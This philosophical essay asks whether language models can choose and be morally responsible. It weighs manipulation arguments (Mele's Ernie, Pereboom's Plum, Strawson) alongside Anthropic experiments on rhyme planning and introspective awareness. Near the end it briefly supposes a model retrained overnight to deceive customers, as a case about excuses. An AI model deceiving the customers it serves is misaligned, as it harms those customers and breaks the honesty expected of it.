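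Even in the first stage, the training objective does not determine which states a model develops. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's point that beliefs might be useful for predicting text, and plans might be too. Keshet says that even models with extra reasoning steps only produce text according to statistical patterns and do not recognize reasons as reasons. But a model could do both, just as a person can weigh reasons while neurons fire.

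Keshet has better evidence in how models behave. A model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, then justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. If it has no record of the earlier conversation, it can't treat what it said there as binding. This is a serious obstacle to making commitments, but memory files like those in Smallville could remove part of it.

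### Planning a rhyme

One experiment bears on Keshet's claim that a model's output does not come from a process that evaluates alternatives. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They gave it a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They always took the most probable token, so the output was not random. Anthropic reports that the researchers had expected the model to write word by word without much forethought.

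Instead, they found states for the words "rabbit" and "habit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. To test whether the model used these states, they suppressed the one for "rabbit", and the line ended in "habit". When they suppressed the state for the rhyming sound instead, the line ended in "jaguar", as TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reports. The planned word also affected the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" state made the model more likely to write "like" to set up the comparison.

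The researchers then inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems. In 70% of cases, the model ended its line with the inserted word, usually with a sensible sentence leading up to it. In the one poem where they tried the insertion at different positions, it had an effect only at the end of the first line, which suggests that the model's plan was fixed at that point.

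This is close to a direct test of List's causal control. When the researchers removed the planned word, the line changed, and when they supplied another word, the model usually wrote a line that led to it. The result is also evidence against the idea that a model trained to predict one token at a time can only improvise. But the researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they studied. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed some plans.

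The experiment also shows limits in the model's planning. After a first line ending in "light", the model followed the inserted plan and ended the second line with "green", which spoiled the rhyme. A good poet about to write "green" would notice the problem and look for another word. The intervention may have been too strong for the model to correct, but in that case the plan controlled the writing regardless of its purpose, which was to make the lines rhyme.

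By McCarthy's standards, the model looks more like a chess program than the delivery robot. It had two candidate endings and used one. The experiment doesn't show that it represented "habit" as something it could write but would not.

### Disowning a word

Keshet also says that models have no perspective from which to endorse or disavow their outputs. Another Anthropic experiment, reported in Lindsey (2025), *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, bears on this claim. The paper studies whether models can report on their own internal states.

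Lindsey wrote part of the model's side of a conversation himself, including an out-of-place word such as "bread". On its next turn, the model described the word as an accident. In another version, he added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activations from before the word appeared, and the model then described the word as intentional. Its answer evidently depended on its earlier activations as well as on the text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and weaker in some others.

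In a related test, Lindsey told models that he might insert a "thought" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. When he inserted a concept at the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named it about 20% of the time. In these cases, the model reported the concept before writing anything from which it could have inferred it. When he inserted nothing, the standard versions of the models did not claim to notice a thought in any of 100 trials. He concludes that models have some functional awareness of their internal states, but that it is highly unreliable.

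These results count against Keshet's flat denial, since a model can sometimes detect whether a word fits what it was about to write. This is still far from taking responsibility for an action. A bank's software may flag a payment that doesn't match a customer's habits, but nobody would say the software disowns the payment. Lindsey says his results are compatible with many mechanisms, including quite simple ones. The experiment also led the model to accept a word it had not written. People can be wrong about what they intended too, but someone who accepts responsibility usually does more than match a word with a memory. They may explain the act, defend it or try to put it right.

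Models can also be wrong about how they reach an answer. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, and it described carrying the 1. In fact it had estimated the sum, worked out the last digit separately, and combined the two. It had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add in a different way.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) partly confirms Lindsey's findings and clarifies their limits. Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's inserted-thought test on large open-source models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what, and they tended to name common, concrete things that nobody had inserted. To own a particular choice, an agent presumably has to know which choice it made, not just that something unusual happened.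 Lederman and Mahowald did not repeat the test with the disowned word, where the model's answer depended on a particular concept.

Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, also found moderate rates of detection and no false alarms across many prompts, though Lindsey is a co-author, so this check is not fully independent. They conclude that the ability comes largely from the later stages of training, and it was strongest when the model was acting as an assistant. Keshet's account of training leaves out these later stages. If he wants to infer what models lack from how developers train them, he has to consider the training that seems to bring out this ability.

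### Language without a cause

René Descartes offered a different standard in 1637. He wrote that someone could build a machine that uttered words, even in response to things that affected its body. But he thought it could never arrange words in varied ways to reply fittingly to whatever people said to it, as even the least intelligent people can.

Today's language models seem to meet this standard, at least as Descartes stated it. In a 2026 draft, *'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'*, Carchidi argues they do not meet the deeper standard behind it. He distinguishes productivity, the ability to form endless new combinations from given elements, from creativity. Speech that is creative in this sense is new and appropriate to its situation, but nothing in the situation causes it. Carchidi takes this idea from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who wrote that a machine may be "impelled" to act but,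 unlike a person, cannot be "inclined".

The argument about people goes back to Chomsky's 1959 criticism of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who had tried to explain speech as a response to stimuli. When two people look at the same photograph of a beach, one might say "Portugal" and the other "I should call my brother." We could say that the first was responding to the coastline and the second to a memory, but we can identify those stimuli only from what each person said, so they do not explain why each person said it.

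Carchidi thinks language models are different because we can identify the stimulus in advance. A model produces output when it receives input, and does nothing without it. He says the same of agents that write software or carry out other long tasks, because their actions come from outside instructions and data. He considers even a model that disproves a famous conjecture productive but unfree. He also argues that a model's answers are appropriate only by standards that people set when they shape it for their own uses. Adding randomness would not help, because a random action is no more likely to suit the situation.

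He is right about randomness, but the claim about stimuli seems to confuse why a model answers with what it answers. A prompt explains why the model answers, but usually doesn't tell us what it will say. If someone shows a model the photograph of the beach and asks for a comment, we know it will comment, but we may not be able to predict the comment from the photograph any better than we could predict a person's. To predict it exactly, we would have to run the network. Descartes's own test also concerned replies to what people say, so responding to a prompt can't by itself disqualify a speaker.

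People start conversations and pursue interests without being asked, while most models are idle between prompts. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is only suspended. He also imagines a drone that patrols a coastline for a long time and responds to threats that nobody had defined in advance. Carchidi could reply that the drone's behaviour would still depend on its instructions and sensors. It surely would, but then his objection is that the drone's behaviour has causes, and compatibilists do not think that causes rule out freedom.

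Human speech may also have causes. Carchidi says that nobody has given a good causal explanation of ordinary speech, but he does not claim that nobody ever could. So he is contrasting machines whose workings engineers largely control with people whose workings scientists only partly understand. If scientists later found the causes of human speech, then by this standard people would have been impelled all along, though they would talk no differently. The standard is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine can choose.

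### What representing options adds

A machine can select an option without representing any, as the cheap robot does. A machine that represents its options can choose in a fuller sense, taking one course *because of* how it compares with another. The delivery robot does this in a very small way. The rhyming experiment is fairly good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes does something similar, although the experiment shows more about how the chosen word guides the line than about how the model compares candidates.

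An agent that chooses for reasons must compare its options differently when those reasons change. The delivery robot would deliver at once if it had a bigger battery, so it responds to one kind of reason. A person could also consider that the parcel contains medicine or that the customer is asleep. Much of this difference looks like one of degree, and better representations could reduce it. Whether the robot would recognize these facts *as* reasons depends on how strictly we define understanding.

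Commitment requires more than a set of options. Suppose the robot has stored the sentence "I promised to deliver this today", and this makes it rank a late delivery lower than it otherwise would. It would then have something that works like a promise, and it could detect when it had broken it. Keshet would object that the promise means nothing to the robot, and giving the robot more options would not meet that objection.

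An agent can also represent its options without being the source of its own aims. The delivery robot charges first because it ranks getting stranded as worse than delivering a parcel late, and its designers wrote that ranking.

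## Agents whose aims were set by a maker

A language model's developers chose the training that shaped whatever aims it has. Someone can grant that such machines compare options and respond to reasons, and still say their choices belong to their makers. Philosophers have developed this objection for human beings, using stories about people whose lives someone else planned.

### Ernie and the goddess

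Alfred Mele published the best-known story in 2006. A goddess called Diana knows the complete state and laws of a deterministic universe, where the past settles everything that happens later. She wants a certain event to occur in thirty years, and works out which fertilised egg would grow into someone who will bring it about. She assembles that egg from atoms inside a woman called Mary. The child, Ernie, grows into a sane, well-informed adult with excellent self-control. Thirty years later he considers an act that would cause the event, judges that it is best and does it. If he has any values that he couldn't give up, they play no part in his decision.

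Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the argument that Mele built on this case. It goes roughly like this:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or morally responsible for anything.
2. In a deterministic universe, nothing about how ordinary zygotes come to exist makes the people who grow from them any freer or more responsible than Ernie.
3. So if determinism is true, nobody is free or morally responsible.

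Mele does not accept the conclusion himself, because he is undecided about the first step.

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument reaches a similar conclusion gradually. In each case, Professor Plum kills a person called White for his own advantage:

1. Neuroscientists alter Plum's brain just before he deliberates, so that he reasons selfishly.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time.
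3. Plum's family and community train him strictly in childhood to reason that way.
4. Plum grows up normally in a deterministic universe and turns out selfish.

According to a summary published by the IEET, a technology ethics institute, Plum's decision meets the usual compatibilist conditions in every case. For example, he endorses the desire he acts on, and he would have held back if he had seen a strong enough reason to. Pereboom thinks Plum is clearly not responsible in case 1. He finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum responsible, so he concludes that Plum is not responsible in case 4 either.

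The earlier cases have rough counterparts in language models. The researchers who inserted "rabbit" into Claude 3.5 Haiku's plan for a poem did something like what the neuroscientists do in case 1. Training is more like cases 2 and 3, because it gives a model lasting dispositions and then leaves it to produce its own answers. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that the interference in case 1 is so direct that it undermines Plum's ability to act intentionally at all. If so, case 1 is a bad starting point for Pereboom. But the paper discusses only that case, so it does not show that training has the same effect.

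### The demand to have made oneself

Galen Strawson thinks that people would be in the same trouble if determinism were false. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, defends what he calls the Basic Argument:

1. Nothing can be the cause of itself.
2. To be truly responsible for their actions, people would have to be the cause of themselves, at least in certain crucial mental respects.
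3. So nobody can be truly responsible.

He uses "true" responsibility to mean the kind that would make sense of eternal reward in heaven or eternal torment in hell, whether or not those places exist.

Strawson imagines someone about to spend their last ten-pound note on a cake when they meet a person collecting for Oxfam. What they do next seems entirely up to them. Suppose they give the money away because they care more about hunger than about cake. According to Strawson, they are truly responsible for the gift only if they are responsible for caring that way, so they must have chosen to care, for reasons. That choice would have depended on earlier values, which they would have had to choose in the light of still earlier values, and so on without end. In fact the series leads back to heredity and early experience, which nobody chooses. A random event in the brain wouldn't make them responsible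 either, because people are no more responsible for chance than for their genes.

Strawson agrees that people can change their characters, but they do so with the desires and strength of will they already have, much as Locke thought people could only combine and divide ideas they already had. To meet Strawson's condition, which is the strictest form of sourcehood, people would have to create their first set of values entirely by themselves. Neither machines nor humans can do this.

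An immaterial soul would have the same problem. Strawson considers a self that stands apart from a person's character and decides whether to follow its promptings, and he points out that this self would also decide as it does because of the way it is. The philosopher Mickelson similarly reads the story about Ernie as one in which he is unfree because he did not create himself in the way that freedom requires, not because the laws of his universe are deterministic.

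Strawson reports that only two of his students rejected the argument in fifteen years. Hartman answers in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* that common sense partly supports and partly contradicts the demand for self-creation, which weakens the case for it. List adds that judges do not ask whether a defendant controlled the whole process that formed his character. These replies seem right about ordinary blame, but they do not show that anyone has the heaven-and-hell kind of responsibility. Strawson notes that many compatibilists have never claimed that anyone does.

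### Kane's undetermined choices

Robert Kane accepts that responsible people must in some sense make themselves, and argues that they can. When someone is torn between duty and desire, their effort to do the right thing may be partly undetermined, so their existing character does not fully explain whether it succeeds. Such choices help form their later character. Kane thinks people can therefore be ultimately responsible for these choices and for later acts that follow from that character without a struggle.

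Strawson asks why the result of an undetermined effort is not just luck. Kane can say that the person had reasons of their own for either outcome, so whatever they do is something they wanted to do. This makes the choice theirs in one good sense, but it doesn't explain how they could be responsible for having those reasons. Strawson also objects that if responsibility requires determinism to be false, nobody can know whether anyone is responsible, because no evidence could show that determinism is false.

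Kane's condition would exclude a fully deterministic machine, but engineers could connect the machine to a source of physical randomness. Even then, a language model's random selection of tokens would not be enough, because nothing in it corresponds to a struggle between motives. Reinforcement learning comes slightly closer, because the model's partly random answers shape its later behaviour, but the training program determines which answers to reinforce. To meet Kane's condition, a machine would need conflicting motives of its own, and its efforts to resolve the conflict would have to shape what it later wanted.

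### Accepting that the designed agent is free

Michael McKenna gives what philosophers call a hard-line reply to Pereboom, which is to accept that a manipulated agent can be free and responsible. He starts from the ordinary Plum of case 4, whom many people would hold responsible, and works backwards. If no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that matters, Plum is responsible in case 1 as well. According to *In Defense of the Four-Case Manipulation Argument for Hard Incompatibilism* (2011), McKenna's own version has six cases and aims only at a stalemate.

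Fischer similarly imagines that an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie when their contraception fails. He thinks this can hardly affect whether Ernie is responsible for an act he performs thirty years later. Fischer thinks it would make no difference if they had wanted a child, or even if they had conceived Ernie because they believed he would perform that act. In another version, a random-number generator at a fertility clinic causes an unconscious robot to implant the zygote. Fischer then replaces the robot with Diana, leaves everything else the same, and again sees no difference in Ernie's responsibility.

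He admits that someone who starts with Diana may reach the opposite conclusion about everyone. This seems right about both arguments, because showing that two cases are alike does not show whether the agents in them are both free or both unfree. Some compatibilists avoid the stalemate by agreeing that Ernie is unfree but rejecting the second step. They point out that Diana had an effective plan for Ernie's act, whereas nobody has such a plan for most people's acts.

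On the hard-line view, a machine's origin is no obstacle to its freedom. Harry Frankfurt held that if people are wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits with the rest of their psychology, it doesn't matter how they came to have it. The same would apply to a machine that had desires of this kind. *The Specification Trap* (2025) also applies compatibilist ideas to AI, borrowing the term "guidance control" from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who use it for acting from one's own mechanism in a way that responds to reasons. A system has such control if it can recognize morally relevant features, react appropriately to moral reasons, respond differently when the reasons differ, and keep its values coherent across contexts. A model that contradicts itself about promises, as in Keshet's example, does badly on the last test, but better training might improve its coherence. None of these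 tests concerns how the system acquired its values, which Fischer and Ravizza think also matters.

### Requiring the right history

Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and enjoys nearly every minute. Beth has thought carefully about her life and decided that other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's without her knowledge. Beth now enjoys the work as much as Ann does, and she approves of her new values when she reflects on them. Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous, so he concludes that autonomy depends on an agent's history as well as on what the agent is like now.

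Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, requires only that agents *lack* a certain kind of history. Roughly, people are not responsible for an act if manipulators recently replaced their values without their consent, they were responsible for having the old values, and the new values led to an act that the old ones would have ruled out. This condition excuses Beth if she now does something her old values would have ruled out, but it does not excuse Ernie, because he had no earlier values for Diana to replace.

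Fischer and Ravizza require agents to *have* a certain history. Agents must make the mechanism behind their actions their own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, they must come to see that their choices affect the world and that they themselves are fair targets for reactions such as gratitude and resentment. They must also base this view of themselves on suitable evidence. Children can do so as they learn how others respond to what they do, and Ernie had thirty years to do the same. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer again prefers a requirement of this kind and argues that compatibilists can meet the challenge of the zygote case.

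Mele objects with the example of Phil, a kind man who believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night, surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Even someone who thinks that responsibility requires this belief may find it hard to accept that Phil deserves no credit just because surgeons implanted it. The example seems to weaken the case that responsibility requires a certain history.

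Under Fischer and Ravizza's account, developers could not make a model responsible just by training it to say it was. The model would have to learn from the consequences of its own conduct to see itself as responsible. A model with fixed weights and no record of its past conversations could hardly do this, though one with a lasting memory might.

Mele's condition seems to apply most naturally to retraining. Suppose developers retrain an honest model overnight so that it deceives customers. It then resembles Beth, except that few people would say the model had been responsible for its honesty. Mele considers a similar problem about young children. Mickey is a nice little boy who is only just old enough to bear any responsibility. Manipulators give him a rascal's values while he sleeps, and in the morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. McKenna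 disagrees about cases like this, because the values a child starts with are "dumb luck" either way. If Mele is right, a retrained model might have an excuse even if it had never been responsible for anything before.

### Engineers as manipulators

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä use Mele's earlier work to argue for a much stronger conclusion. They argue that even if engineers gave a robot every capacity that responsibility requires, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on its values, it would not be responsible, because other agents designed its character. Their argument depends on Mele's notion of a compelled attitude, which is roughly one that agents cannot get rid of and did not arrange to have. They say that learning would not free the robot, because it needs some objective, such as a reward function, before it will learn or do anything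 else.

Hakli and Mäkelä expect the objection that genes and upbringing program people too. They answer that the *kind* of outside influence matters. A soldier's son may grow up with his father's values, become a mercenary, and then reject those values and work for peace. They doubt that a robot could replace its basic aims like this.

That is a difference between people and many robots, but it doesn't separate all robots from all people. Hakli and Mäkelä follow Mele in saying that the source of a compelled attitude need not be an agent, so evolution could be such a source. Most people cannot get rid of their aversion to pain, and they did not arrange to have it. Hakli and Mäkelä would need to explain why a few compelled aims undermine a robot's responsibility but not a person's.

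Their account of reward also does not fit every trained system. A language model trained with rewards need not want reward, just as people need not want as many descendants as possible, even though natural selection favoured those who had more. The model may have acquired other aims, or none, and researchers would have to study it to find out whether it could abandon any aims it had.

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares machines to people under covert manipulation, because designers determine the beliefs and desires from which a machine chooses. But he makes an exception for designs abstract and general enough to leave the machine the freedom it needs to be responsible. This makes the excuse a matter of degree, which seems sensible. Diana planned one particular act, whereas the developers of a language model usually aim at general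 traits, such as helpfulness, and cannot predict most of what it will write, so in this respect they are more like strict parents.

### The origin of a choice and the origin of content

The argument that a machine's aims belong to its makers resembles the argument that its states have only derived content. In both, critics say that the machine got something from outside and so does not really have it. Defenders reply to both that people also owe their thoughts and values to evolution and upbringing. Dennett made this reply about content, using the example of a robot and its sleeping owner.

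*Artificial Moral Agency*, a thesis, describes a "Moral Decision Machine" with a database of situations that people have faced. When it has to negotiate with a hostage-taker, it finds the closest match and does what the human negotiator did. The thesis argues that this machine responds to moral reasons well enough but is not a moral agent, because it relies entirely on other people's moral judgement, like someone who accepts that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. The thesis extends this conclusion to many other artificial systems. It would apply to a language model that only reproduced people's verdicts. A model that had learned general principles and could apply them to new cases would be more like an adult whose parents taught her right from wrong.

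Both arguments also raise the question of where a series begins. Borrowed content must originate somewhere, perhaps in natural selection, whereas Strawson concludes that true responsibility never begins. Mele points out that newborn babies are responsible for nothing. If they grow into children who are responsible for some of their acts, then people can be responsible for an act without being responsible for any part of the state of mind that produced it. Strawson would deny that children or adults ever acquire the kind of responsibility he means. But his demand that people be responsible for the state of mind behind an act resembles Locke's principle that a cause must contain the powers of its effect. Someone who rejects that principle for thought may reasonably ask why responsibility should be different.

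The comparison is also weaker because a designer, unlike evolution, has intentions. A maker's intentions can determine what a state is about, as they did for the vending machine's coin detector. But Diana's intentions give Ernie no ability or desire that he would have lacked if the same atoms had come together by accident. They do mean that she has used him for her own purposes and may share the blame for what he does. Developers could likewise share the blame for a model's act, but that alone would not show that the model had not chosen it.

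Developers can also intervene later. If they notice that a model has departed from their aims, they can retrain it, whereas natural selection cannot detect and reverse a couple's decision not to have children. This continuing control makes the model less independent than Ernie, whom Diana leaves alone for thirty years, but a machine with the same origin could be free of such control.

Mele imagines Athena, who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values, and compares her with Davidson's Swampman. If Davidson is right that a being with no history has no thoughts at first, Athena cannot yet act. If he is wrong and Athena is possible, Mele thinks she could be responsible for the first thing she does, since nobody has tampered with her values. A network whose weights came from a random number generator would be in a similar position. Mele's condition gives no reason to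 deny that its choices are its own, but if teleosemantics is right and choosing requires beliefs with content, the network has not yet made any choices.
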